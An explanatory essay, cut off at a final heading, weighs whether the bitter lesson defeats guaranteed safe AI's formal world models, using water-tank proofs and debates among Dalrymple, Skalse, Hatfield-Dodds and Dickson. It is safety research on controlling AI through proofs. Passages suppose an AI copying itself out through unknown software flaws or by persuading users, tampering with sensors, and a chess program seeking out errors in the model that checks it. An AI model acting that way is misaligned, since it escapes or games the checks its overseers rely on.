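# The bitter lesson objection to hand-built formal world models

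## Formal world models and the bitter lesson

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling AI systems by mathematical proof. Engineers write a formal world model, which describes how the world responds to an AI system's actions in a language with exact mathematical meaning. The system may act only where a proof shows that the consequences stay within limits people have set. The term "world model" alone is broader and covers anything used to predict or reason about how a system's surroundings respond to its actions, whether equations, program code or the weights of a neural network.

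The bitter lesson is a claim about the history of AI. In his web essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use more computation outperform, in the long run, methods that rely on researchers' built-in knowledge of a subject. Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards by trial and error.

Together, the two ideas lead to the objection that if people have to write the formal world models, those models will lose out as hand-written chess knowledge and hand-designed vision systems did, and so will the proofs that rest on them. The strength of this objection depends on what a world model must do inside a proof and on exactly what lost in the cases Sutton collected.

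### A model, a specification and a verifier

The fullest statement of the proposal is the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components together produce this guarantee. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier supplies a certificate, usually a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

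Suppose an AI system controls a home's hot-water tank and heats the water when electricity is cheap. To prevent scalding, the safety specification is that the water never reaches 50 degrees. The world model consists of two statements: the water warms by at most 2 degrees a minute when the heater is on, and it does not warm when the heater is off. The system reads the thermometer once a minute, and a fixed rule keeps the heater off for the next minute whenever the reading is 47 or more. The verifier checks a two-line proof. If the reading is below 47, the water can gain at most 2 degrees before the next reading, so it stays under 49. If the reading is 47 or more, the heater is off and the water does not warm. The proof does not depend on how the AI system picks its heating times, which could come from a neural network that nobody understands.

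The family includes a world model because its guarantees are about outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without one, a verifier can only establish relations between a system's inputs and its outputs, such as "the heater is off when the reading is 47". To prove that the water stays below 50, the verifier also needs a description of how the tank behaves. The paper also allows guarantees weaker than a proof, either a reliable upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing time.

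Certificates matter because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), an earlier proposal in the same family, relies heavily on this. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but the checker for MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. People can therefore accept a proof from a source they do not trust, including the AI system whose actions are in question.

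No checker can establish that the heater adds at most 2 degrees a minute. If a plumber fits a stronger one, the proof remains valid and the water may scald. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", and adds that the methods of the time could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Critics such as Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, reply that the architecture has only moved the problem into the world model.

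The proposal still has public funding. Dalrymple wrote the paper while at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body that runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, in its original thesis of early 2024 the programme aimed to demonstrate that frontier AI can do economically valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. The programme is also putting £22m into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

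### Soundness and exactness

A model is sound if everything that follows from it is true of the real system, and exact if it determines what the real system will do. A safety proof needs soundness first, and a model can easily be sound without being exact. Nora Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the example of a model that puts a temperature below 50, which can be correct while leaving the actual temperature open.

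In the hot-water tank, "at most 2 degrees a minute" may be well above the typical rate. Suppose the water usually warms by 1.3 degrees a minute. A model with a fixed rate of 1.3 would forecast better on nearly every day of the year, but it would be wrong on the morning when the tank is half empty and the smaller volume heats faster. A proof that assumes the fixed rate fails that morning, while one that assumes the cruder limit still holds, provided the water never warms faster than 2 degrees a minute.

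The cruder kind of model is called a sound overapproximation. It allows every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more. Whenever the real tank can pass from one state to another, the model must contain a matching step, but it may also contain steps that no real tank takes. If the model allows too much, its guarantees can be vacuous, meaning true but useless. For example, "at most 60 degrees a minute" is surely true of a household heater, but with that model the only thing anyone can prove safe is leaving the heater off.

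Dalrymple and colleagues also propose using this sort of slack to deal with people. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest using nondeterminism, which here means listing the things a person might do, without specifying which are likely, and requiring the proof to hold for every one of them. For example, the model allows for the family opening the hot tap at any minute of the day, so it cannot be wrong about when they will do it.

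Machine-learning researchers usually score a predictive model differently, by its average error on fresh data. This is closer to a measure of exactness, and a model can do very well on it while being badly wrong in the rare case that a safety proof is meant to cover.

### The ladder of world models

Dalrymple and colleagues arrange ways of getting a world model on a scale, according to how much safety each would give if it worked:

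- Level 0: no world model. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and in the way engineers built the system.
- Level 1: a trained simulator that works as a black box.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system that generates probabilistic causal models (models of what causes what, and how probably). Researchers can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to particular models that people made, for instance ones from the scientific literature.
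- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models, possibly generated with the help of machine learning, that human experts in the domain have audited in full.
- Level 4: world models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the fundamental laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model again, but for the opposite reason. The safety specification has to hold in every possible world.

The levels differ in how well people can inspect a model and what they can prove about it. None is defined by who wrote the model. The paper does discuss models that engineers write by hand, such as controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, and simulators for epidemics and particle physics. It places this manual approach at Level 4 or 5, which seems inconsistent with its own definitions. Nobody has derived an epidemic simulator from the laws of physics, and Level 5 has no model in it. The paper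 probably ranks manual models this high because, as it argues, their makers best understand the assumptions and where they stop applying.

According to the same passage, it may be impossible to write a sufficiently accurate model by hand for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, which concedes a good deal to the bitter lesson. The paper's alternatives are to have language models write probabilistic programs (Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the result) or to learn a distribution of theories statistically from data (Level 2, or 4 if the model passes further checks). Guaranteed safe AI therefore does not depend on hand-built models.

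### Sutton's argument

Sutton's essay starts from the observation that the cost of a unit of computation has been falling exponentially for decades, while the computer available to a research project barely improves during the project's short life. With a fixed amount of computation, nearly the only way to do better is to build in what people know about the problem. Researchers do this because it helps, and they find it satisfying. A little later, far more computation becomes available. Sutton argues that the built-in knowledge has by then become a hindrance, because it tends to complicate a method in ways that leave it less able to use the extra computation. The researchers have also invested their time and loyalty in it. Their progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search (trying out very many possibilities) and learning (adjusting a system from data or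 experience). In his view, these two kinds of method keep improving with more computation, without any visible limit.

He supports this with four cases.

- In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had been working on ways to encode human understanding of the game.
- Go followed the same course twenty years later, with a second ingredient: programs played against themselves and learned from those games how to judge a position.
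- In speech recognition the turn came in a competition that DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation.
- In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges, for cylinder-like shapes or for hand-designed image features. Deep neural networks replaced all of that.

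Sutton argues that people should build in only the "meta-methods", the search and learning procedures that can find good approximations on their own. He would leave out simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, because he sees the outside world as endlessly complex and thinks its complexity does not belong in the design. This is the part of his essay that bears most directly on guaranteed safe AI, since a hand-written world model for a robot or a car would describe little besides space, objects and other agents.

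Sutton's argument is an induction from four histories plus a plausible mechanism. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he called the lesson an empirical observation about one period of some 70 years, which need not hold for the next 70. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen, in rough notes on the essay, raised a different worry, that "ultimately" sets no date. He suggested, only as a guess, that the self-taught methods which later mastered chess would have lost badly to the 1997 program if anyone had tried them on the computers of 1997. A rule about the long run therefore gives little guidance to an engineer who must certify something this year.

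### How much of a model people build

Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess program, is a less pure example than the essay suggests. It searched around 200 million positions a second and evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which, Nielsen notes, came from expert knowledge of chess. One feature gave a rook about half the value of an open file when the pawn blocking it could capture an enemy pawn. According to the program's designers, that feature was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, which seems right.

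"Hand-built" is a matter of degree, because a model's structure and its parameters can come from different sources. In the tank model, the structure is the statement that heating has a ceiling, and the parameter is the 2. An engineer might take both from a textbook, or might write the structure and measure the 2 on the real tank. Both models count as hand-built here, because people wrote down the structure. In a learned model, the structure also comes mainly from training, usually of a neural network. Many models fall in between. Ammann describes the simulator in which Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot. It uses three extra springs to represent the contact between ball and soft rubber, the hardest part to model, and the team fitted the simulation to data. The vision networks that Sutton praises also contain some human structure. He acknowledges that they use convolution, which applies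 the same small filter all over an image, and certain invariances. Human knowledge can also enter through the training data. In the interview with Patel, Sutton left open whether large language models, which learn from what people have written, are an instance of the bitter lesson or will themselves be overtaken by methods that rely less on human knowledge.

A formal world model need not be hand-built, though in the past most were. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) argues this for language. It accepts Sutton's history and agrees that logical grammars lost to statistical methods, but it attributes the loss to the labour involved rather than to the logical representation. Linguists had to write every rule and curate every dictionary entry, so coverage grew only as fast as people worked. This is one paper's diagnosis of one field. If it holds more widely, the bitter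 lesson is an objection only to writing formal models by hand.

### Three things called a model

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "model", which people in this dispute use for at least three things. Sutton told Patel that he is uncomfortable with calling everything a model. He split an agent into a policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that works out the current state, and a transition model that predicts an action's results.

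A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. In the house with the hot-water tank, it determines when the water is heated. A predictive model forecasts what will happen, for example that the water will be at 44.6 degrees at seven o'clock if heating starts at six, and the policy may use such forecasts to plan. A proof model is the description of the system that the proof relies on, which here consists of the two statements about heating with the power on and off. The owner could replace the policy and the predictive model with better learned ones every month, and the proof would not change as long as the cut-off rule at 47 degrees stayed in force.

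Sutton's four cases (chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision) concern acting and perceiving. Chess and Go programs choose moves, and the methods that lost were hand-made policies and hand-made evaluations of positions. The rules already specify how the board responds to a move, so nobody had to discover it. Speech and vision programs recognise their input, which is perception in Sutton's scheme. A hidden Markov model is a statistical model of speech, but it does not predict the consequences of the system's actions. In none of the four cases did a hand-built model of the consequences of action lose to a learned one, and none of them involves a safety proof.

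His conclusions go beyond the cases he cites. He told Patel that the transition model has to come from experience, from doing things and seeing what happens. "The empirical world has to be learned," he said, and contrasted it with mathematics, which he finds closer to computation and planning. This implies that hand-built predictive models should also lose to learned ones. Older evidence supports him. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, recounts how early AI researchers tried to write world models as logical rules, and how projects such as CYC, a vast hand-made store of everyday knowledge, could not cope with uncertainty or with the exceptions that common sense allows for. The survey concludes that purely symbolic world models do not scale to open-ended domains, but it credits later progress to changes in what models represent as well as to scale.

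CYC was meant to cover common sense in general, while a proof about a hot-water tank needs almost none. A model used for proofs also fails under different conditions from a game-playing policy or a predictive model, which loses when a rival wins more games or forecasts more accurately. The proof model fails if the real tank does something the model rules out, or if the model permits so much that no useful action can be proved safe. Better forecasts from a rival cause neither failure, though they may well provide the first evidence that an upper limit assumed in the proof model was wrong.

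## The case that hand-built models will lose

Sutton's essay is about making AI systems perform well, and it does not discuss safety proofs. To turn it into an objection to guaranteed safe AI, a critic has to add claims about what a formal world model must be able to do and about what developers will put up with. The strongest version combines points that several critics have made separately:

1. Hand-built models plateau. People can add rules and equations only as fast as they can write and check them, while learned models keep improving as computation gets cheaper.
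2. A model used to judge a capable AI's actions has to predict their effects about as well as the AI can.
3. A model that predicts this well will be a learned one, too opaque for anyone to prove much about. A model that people can write and audit will be too weak: it will either miss dangers or forbid almost everything.
4. Developers will not accept the loss of performance that comes from holding a capable AI to actions that a weak model can approve.

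If all four hold, a hand-built model will eventually predict worse than the AI it has to check. Learning the model from data instead would mean giving up the proof. Making the hand-built model more cautious would forbid the AI from doing almost anything, and developers would not ship such an AI.

Only the claim that hand-built systems plateau comes from Sutton, whose examples involve acting and perceiving. Critics of guaranteed safe AI added the claims about how accurately a model must predict and how weak an auditable model will be. The claim about developers is a forecast of commercial behaviour and needs its own evidence.

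### A checker as capable as the AI

The objection depends mostly on the claim that the model must predict about as well as the AI. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one commenter thought the plan was for people to build an interpretable world model by hand that was as smart as the AI, and judged this "very likely to be totally unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labor". The commenter was less confident that proof checking would also fail, and still thought the plan was reasonable to explore as a moonshot.

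The commenter expects the approach to fail even if AI systems do the modelling, because the model would still have to be both interpretable and about as good at prediction as the AI. The objection therefore covers more than the effort of writing models by hand.

A defender of the paper replied that nobody has to build the model by hand, and that it need only predict the variables that matter to the safety specification. The commenter answered that almost anything can influence those variables. Whether a person comes to harm is a single yes-or-no question, but a chemical, a traffic light or bad advice can each decide it. The commenter compared the reply to asking for a text predictor that has to match the AI only on scientific papers, and only in lower case, since dropping the capital letters hardly makes the task easier.

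The commenter also imagined a world model as smart as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that someone could by magic understand completely. The commenter thought this model would be useless for checking anything that existing tools cannot check, and that a useful one would have to be smarter than GPT-3 or have very different abilities. The defender agreed that GPT-3's wide but shallow knowledge would not help much with safety proofs, and argued that proofs need narrow, deep knowledge.

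Detail also makes safety harder to prove. A safety proof has to cover every situation in the specification, but detailed simulations often take too much computation to run on more than a few. The commenter was very sceptical that anyone could prove much about the predictions of a model that is impractical to run.

How far this applies depends on what the AI can do. In the hot-water tank example, even a brilliant AI can only switch the heater on or off. The claim is far more plausible when the AI produces computer code, chemical designs or advice, because their effects depend on their content.

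### The zero-day example

Another participant in the online debate used zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about, to ask what a formal world model would have to contain. Suppose a computer's owner wants only a screen that correctly shows which program is running, and an AI may submit programs to run on the machine. A program that exploits a zero-day could tamper with the display, so the world model has to cover that possibility even though nobody knows where the flaw is.

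The model could describe every flaw in the machine, but someone would have to find them all first. Alternatively, someone could prove that the machine has no relevant flaws, which means verifying its software and hardware. The remaining option is for the model to treat anything unfamiliar a program does as a possible zero-day, in which case the verifier rejects the program.

The commenter who called the hand-built model unworkable argued that caution helps very little here. Suppose the AI submits a thousand programs, of which 999 are harmless and one exploits an unknown flaw. A sound verifier can approve only programs that it can definitely distinguish from an attack using the model. If it cannot distinguish the exploit from the rest, it has to reject all thousand. The commenter concluded that distinguishing harmless programs from attacks well probably takes nearly as much intelligence as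 the AI has.

Others in the debate suggested judging each action instead of the whole machine. The verifier would then only have to show that a particular program is extremely unlikely to exploit a flaw in the computer, not that the computer has no flaws. Developers could also penalise the AI during training whenever the model fails to rule out an exploit, which should push the AI towards simple programs that are easy to verify. The participant who had raised the example agreed that judging single actions sounded easier, but knew of no formal process that could do it without rejecting too many harmless programs.

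The example is strongest for an ordinary computer running millions of lines of unverified code. Verifying the machine itself looks more feasible than it did in 2024. Tegmark (2025), in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, reported that success rates for automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI systems had to write code together with a proof that it met a specification, they succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These are success rates on separate tasks, and a whole machine also needs a verified operating system and processor. Lummis (2026), in the announcement *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, also cautions that language models' most impressive proofs are of mathematical theorems, and that the same techniques do not carry over directly to proving that software meets its specification.

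### Too opaque or too weak

A learned world model would avoid the plateau, but someone would then have to prove things about a neural network. Hatfield-Dodds maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis and spent much of a PhD on related questions. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said that even a small network, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than existing verification tools can usefully handle. He added that a common shortcut, treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, makes the conclusions irrelevant to the program that runs.

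In an exchange below the list of proposed projects in *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), an advocate of provable safety suggested interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range that certainly contains it. If the range for the output contains no dangerous values, the system is safe. A critic replied that for a large language model such as Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, the ranges would grow so wide that the bounds, though sound, would be useless for proving safety.

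The advocate conceded that computed ranges can become far too wide and gave a small example. The function f(x) = x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1, always equals 0. Simple interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated, so it computes a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1. The resulting range is correct because it contains 0, but it gives almost no information about the function's value.

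Splitting the input narrows the range. If the calculation runs separately for x between 0 and 0.5 and for x between 0.5 and 1, the range shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5, and with n equal pieces it is −1/n to 1/n. But cutting each of d inputs into n pieces requires nᵈ calculations, so ten pieces for each of twenty inputs requires 10²⁰. Cleverer methods track how quantities depend on one another, and the advocate expected AI theorem provers to find much tighter bounds. He also allowed that bounding large networks may not be a fruitful approach, and preferred to make the AI write a small program or control policy along with a proof that it is safe. This doesn't involve examining the network, but the proof still needs a model of the world in which the program runs.

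Hand-built models become similarly useless when their makers are too cautious. Another reader of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues expected that an AI forced to act conservatively enough to be safe would end in "paralysis". It would do nothing, or it would keep the world locked into whichever path looked least harmful. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Goldhaber and Omohundro's list, set the exercise of writing a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the biologist Kevin Esvelt's research. This is hard because dangerous and protective work use the same equipment and many of the same steps. A crude upper limit like the tank's 2 degrees a minute would not separate them.

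### Lost performance

In the same talk, Hatfield-Dodds applied the lesson of scale to some advocates' proposal that AI write formally verified programs for people to use in place of general-purpose AI. He called this "uncompetitive", because he does not expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He is happy for people to use explicit software wherever it does perform better, but the remaining tasks carry their own risks.

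He also doubted that a world of verified tools would stay free of agents. A user can turn a sufficiently able tool into an agent with a few lines of code that repeatedly query it for the best action and have it write the answer as commands for a robot. Anyone who finds the safe version too limited can therefore easily get around it.

It is less clear that developers would refuse to give up performance for safety. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) partly agrees with the view that people will pay for the safety they need once AI systems enter critical applications, and it expects safety to become essential to the usefulness of more agentic systems. If so, a safety layer can be part of the product's performance. The essay does not rely on this, however, because markets and institutions adapt more slowly than the technology changes. Developers might therefore reject a formal layer at first and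 accept it later, perhaps after an accident. They are most likely to refuse lost performance where customers cannot see the risk or somebody else bears it.

### Objections that do not need the bitter lesson

Several of the best-known criticisms do not depend on learning having outperformed hand-written knowledge. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann names Hatfield-Dodds's talk and Andrew Dickson's post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the two most substantive critiques.

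Dickson points out that DNA synthesisers are on sale without proof that they cannot make smallpox, and that drones fly without proof that they cannot crash. Such proofs would be worth a great deal of money even without any new danger from AI. He reasons that if they were remotely practical, several examples would come to mind at once, and none does. He concludes that people should by default be sceptical of promises of such proofs.

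The closest success Dickson finds is the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the system for design errors. The check covered the computer's internal logic but not the physics of the landing or the chance of a broken transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software verification would not reduce the other 80%.

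He thinks the gap is much wider for living things. In 2022, researchers in Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He argues that to show a DNA sequence is harmless, a model would have to follow its effects through a whole body for years.

A reader objected that this tests a far more ambitious proposal than the one actually made. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and checking an order against a fixed list does not require simulating a body. The objection seems fair, but a proof that relies on a fixed list is less useful, because a new pathogen would not be on the list.

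Dickson's argument is strong against promises of quick results. It is weaker evidence about what is possible in principle, since manufacturers may have skipped such proofs because no customer demanded them or because expert labour was too expensive. It also does not favour learned models, which have not produced a proof about drones or DNA either.

Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that the framework only moves the problem, because after a successful proof the developer still has to convince everyone that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather people ask directly what could go wrong and why it would or would not. He said the model required for DNA would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in a human body does. A learned model would also need evidence that it matches reality, and would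 be harder to inspect.

Moving a problem can still be progress if it becomes easier to solve. In the tank example, the open question shrinks from "what might this AI do?" to "can the water ever warm faster than 2 degrees a minute?", which a plumber can answer by measuring. Nobody has shown a similar reduction for a biology laboratory. Replying to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of current or near-future AI to argue that it is important. He called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration.

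Cryptographers have worked on provable security for decades. A commenter below Goldhaber and Omohundro's list who had worked in that field recalled that researchers often proved a scheme secure and then found a mistake in the proof or in the definition of "secure". He thought safety would be harder to define for an AI system, and that there would be much less time to correct the definition. Most of this worry is about the specification, and would remain even if the world model were perfect.

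### What the objection predicts

If hand-built models plateau, they should fall behind learned models at any forecasting task where the learned models can use more data and computation. A hand-built model that is still the best at its task after years of cheap computation would be evidence against the claim. The evidence would be mixed if the best learned systems in a field depend on a simulator that people wrote.

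If a checker must predict about as well as the AI, then a fixed formal model should approve a smaller share of the useful actions AI systems propose as those systems improve. Its owners would have to keep extending or overriding it. The claim would be less plausible if one simple model stayed in force through several generations of AI controllers that all did their jobs well.

The claim that auditable models are too weak implies that nobody will produce a useful safety proof for an open setting, such as an ordinary computer that runs whatever code an AI writes. One convincing demonstration of such a proof would refute the claim, while successes in closed settings would only narrow it.

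If the bitter lesson applies to formal safety layers, companies will probably drop them once learned systems work better without them. Companies keeping the layers by choice would be evidence against this prediction, but keeping them because a law requires it would show only that regulation can override the commercial pressure.

Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 on a related prediction, that nobody would build a mechanical lock with a proof that it cannot be picked. Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed such a lock as one of their projects, and a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted the bet. For the co-author to win, somebody must have a verified design that allows at least a thousand different keys, and at least three working copies, by the end of 2026. Expert attempts to pick the lock must then have failed by the end of 2027. At those odds the co-author needs a chance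 of about 9% to break even, and later reported an estimate below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.

The lock tests whether a formal model of a physical object can support a proof against a clever attacker. No learned model competes with it, so the result will be evidence about Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's doubts more than about the bitter lesson. Hatfield-Dodds also wins if nobody tries to build the lock, but that would be evidence about funding and interest more than about whether formal models can work.

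## The reply that a narrow, cautious model is enough

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI can accept that learned models will keep getting better at forecasting and that hand-built ones will fall behind. Their first reply is that a safety proof does not need a good forecaster. If they are right, a checker can be much worse at prediction than the AI it checks, and a crude model can stay in use however good the forecasters become.

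### What the proof requires

A behaviour, in this argument, is a complete history of a system over some period, such as the level of water in a tank at every moment of a day. Let R be the set of behaviours the real system can show, M the set of behaviours the model allows, and U the set of unsafe behaviours. The argument has two premises:

1. R ⊆ M. Every real behaviour is among the model's behaviours.
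2. M ∩ U = ∅. None of the model's behaviours is unsafe.

It follows that no real behaviour is unsafe (R ∩ U = ∅). Any unsafe real behaviour would belong to M by the first premise, but by the second premise M contains nothing unsafe.

This argument does not depend on average accuracy. M may contain any number of behaviours that never happen, and the model need not assign them probabilities. The verifier proves the second premise, but the first is a claim about the world, so engineers have to support it with physics, measurement and careful design.

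They can do so one step at a time, without comparing whole histories. In a sound overapproximation, every step of the real system has a matching step in the model, so if the starting states match, then by induction histories of any length match too. The model's description of a state can leave out nearly everything. For example, it can describe a water tank by its water level alone, without the water's temperature or the ripples on its surface.

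Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI is a little weaker than the argument above. It requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification, and to overapproximate them conservatively "if feasible". Where that is not feasible, the first premise fails and developers have only an estimate of the risk.

### A storage tank

Suppose a factory has a storage tank with a floor area of 2 square metres, and the safety specification is that the water never rises above 2.0 metres. An AI system controls the inlet and may open and close it as it likes. An alarm goes off when the level reaches 1.9 metres, and a drain then opens and stays open until the level is back down to 1.5. The formal model consists of three statements:

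- The inflow is always between 0 and 0.04 cubic metres a second.
- The open drain removes at least 0.05 cubic metres a second.
- The drain opens at most 5 seconds after the alarm.

An inflow of 0.04 cubic metres a second over 2 square metres raises the level by 0.02 metres a second. In the 5 seconds before the drain opens, the water rises by at most 0.10 metres, from 1.9 to 2.0. Once the drain is open, outflow exceeds inflow by at least 0.01 cubic metres a second, and the level falls. The proof covers every pattern of inflow, including the worst one an AI system could choose.

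Suppose someone trains a neural network to forecast the level 5 seconds ahead, and its average error on test data is 1 centimetre. Its forecasts are much more accurate than the formal model's. If the inflow usually runs at half its maximum, the water usually rises 5 centimetres in 5 seconds, so using the formal model's limit of 10 centimetres as a forecast would usually give an error of 5 centimetres.

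The network's average error, however, proves nothing about the tank. A network that was wrong by half a centimetre 99 times in 100, and by half a metre once, would also have an average error of about 1 centimetre. The average also covers only the conditions in the test data, and an AI system that controls the inlet may create different ones.

The figure is only an average. If someone could prove that the network's error never exceeds 1 centimetre, its forecasts could go into the proof, and it would not matter that the network is learned. Dalrymple described how this might work in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The equations of fluid flow are very hard to solve, but once a neural network has produced a candidate solution, it is easy to calculate how far the candidate departs from the equations. Turning that departure into a limit on the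 forecast's error takes further mathematics. In his scheme, a proof's basic assumptions are always explicit scientific statements, and a neural network may contribute only where the proof itself limits the network's error.

Like the model of the hot-water tank, the formal model can also fail when conditions change. If somebody connects a stronger pump and the inflow reaches 0.045, the first premise is false, and the water can rise 11.25 centimetres before the drain opens, which takes it above 2.0 metres.

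### When the guarantee becomes vacuous

Suppose the engineers do not know the pump well and can only be sure that the inflow stays below 0.06 cubic metres a second. Setting the alarm lower does not help, because with 0.06 flowing in and 0.05 flowing out, the water keeps rising by half a centimetre a second even after the drain has opened. An alarm at 0.5 metres would only delay the overflow by a few minutes, and no other level would prevent it. The model is still sound, but the guarantee is vacuous because the only thing anyone can prove safe is keeping the inlet shut.

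In this example, extra caution makes little difference up to a limit of 0.05. Raising the limit from 0.04 to 0.05 means the alarm has to be at 1.875 metres instead of 1.9, which gives up 2.5 centimetres of the tank. Above 0.05, no alarm setting is safe. The model can therefore be crude about almost everything, as long as it is precise enough to show that the drain can keep up.

Engineers who run into this limit can change the tank, an option forecasters do not have. A plate with a small hole in the inlet pipe would keep the inflow below 0.05 whatever the pump does, and a wider drain would raise the limit. Advocates of provable safety rely heavily on being able to change the design. They want people to design systems so that proofs about them are possible, and do not expect to prove much about existing systems. This approach does not work for human bodies or most of the natural world, because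 people did not design them.

In the online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, the commenter who had called hand-built models unworkable asked how a system that has to be cautious over a million candidate models would ever do anything. Joar Skalse, one of the paper's two lead authors, replied with an example. If a building is picked at random from anywhere on Earth, any particular floor plan may have a probability below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof.

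In the same way, a million models can differ on nearly everything and still all imply the one fact a proof uses. But in the case of the tank with the unknown pump, the candidate models differ on whether the drain can keep up, which is the fact the proof needs.

### The dispute over intermediate variables

The commenter mainly argued that almost anything in the world can influence whether a person comes to harm, so predicting the safety variables is as hard as predicting the world. Skalse answered with examples of proofs that people already produce. Cryptographers prove that a protocol is unbreakable, under stated assumptions, without modelling the people who use it. Programmers prove that a program will finish within a fixed time and memory without predicting its inputs. Engineers prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given magnitude without modelling the Earth's climate.

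These proofs work because all the possible causes act through a point where somebody can set a limit. The inflow to the storage tank may depend on the weather, the price of electricity, the operator's mood and the AI system's plans, but all of these affect the level through the same pipe. Proving that the tank will not overflow therefore requires knowing only the pipe's maximum flow, while forecasting the level would require tracking every cause. A safe-distance rule for cars similarly relies on a limit on how hard the car in front can brake.

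The commenter's comparison with a lower-case text predictor is fair for forecasting, but it doesn't apply to a proof that depends only on a limit.

The commenter is right about specifications for which no such point exists. Dalrymple and colleagues write that a specification that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful may depend on many facts in complicated ways. Limiting the length or vocabulary of the advice would not separate good advice from bad. The zero-day example fails for the same reason, since a model that cannot distinguish an exploit from ordinary code has to forbid both.

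Skalse suggested that some specifications for AI systems might not need a very detailed world model, such as that the AI never copies itself to an external computer, never communicates outside a trusted channel, or never tampers with a particular sensor. He accepted that more ambitious specifications might need a more detailed model. But even a short specification may need a large model. If the AI runs on an isolated computer with a single cable, engineers can list the ways it could copy itself elsewhere. On an ordinary networked computer, it might copy itself through an unknown software flaw or by persuading a user to help, so the model would have to cover software flaws and users.

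The commenter's point about existing tools is harder to answer. Engineers can already verify bridges and some software, so a new world model has to let them verify other interesting cases. The commenter doubted that it could unless it was very capable. Skalse proposed a detailed model of the human body that people could use to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. They could then use it to check an AI system that designs drugs, even if that system contained a lot of information that the model left out.

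He acknowledged that nobody has such a model, and that nobody could run it often enough if they did, but he thought AI tools might make one possible before long. The commenter seems to have the stronger argument here. Skalse showed that people can ignore most of the world's complexity in small, closed cases, but for larger cases he only asked why the same should not hold.

He had a stronger argument against the idea that a checker must match the AI. Learning the rules of chess is much easier than learning to play chess well, so a world model of chess is far simpler than the policy it helps to check. Someone could train a network to model the rules, and then prove that a chess program cannot lose within a certain number of moves according to that model. This would give better assurance than letting people play against the program to look for weaknesses.

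However, a simple model does not always allow a short proof. If the opponent has around 30 legal moves at each turn, ten turns allow about 600 trillion different games, and a proof has to cover all of them. Skalse also conceded that a learned model of the rules would probably contain some errors and that the chess program might seek them out. A low overall error rate gives little protection against a system that can choose which situations it gets into.

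Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general answer to the worry that the world is too complex to model. They argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated plans, as they do in the most alarming scenarios, it must also be possible to create sufficiently accurate world models. This shows at most that accurate prediction is possible, perhaps only by a huge neural network that nobody understands. It does not answer the objection that any model this good would be too opaque for proofs.

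### Ammann's version and its limits

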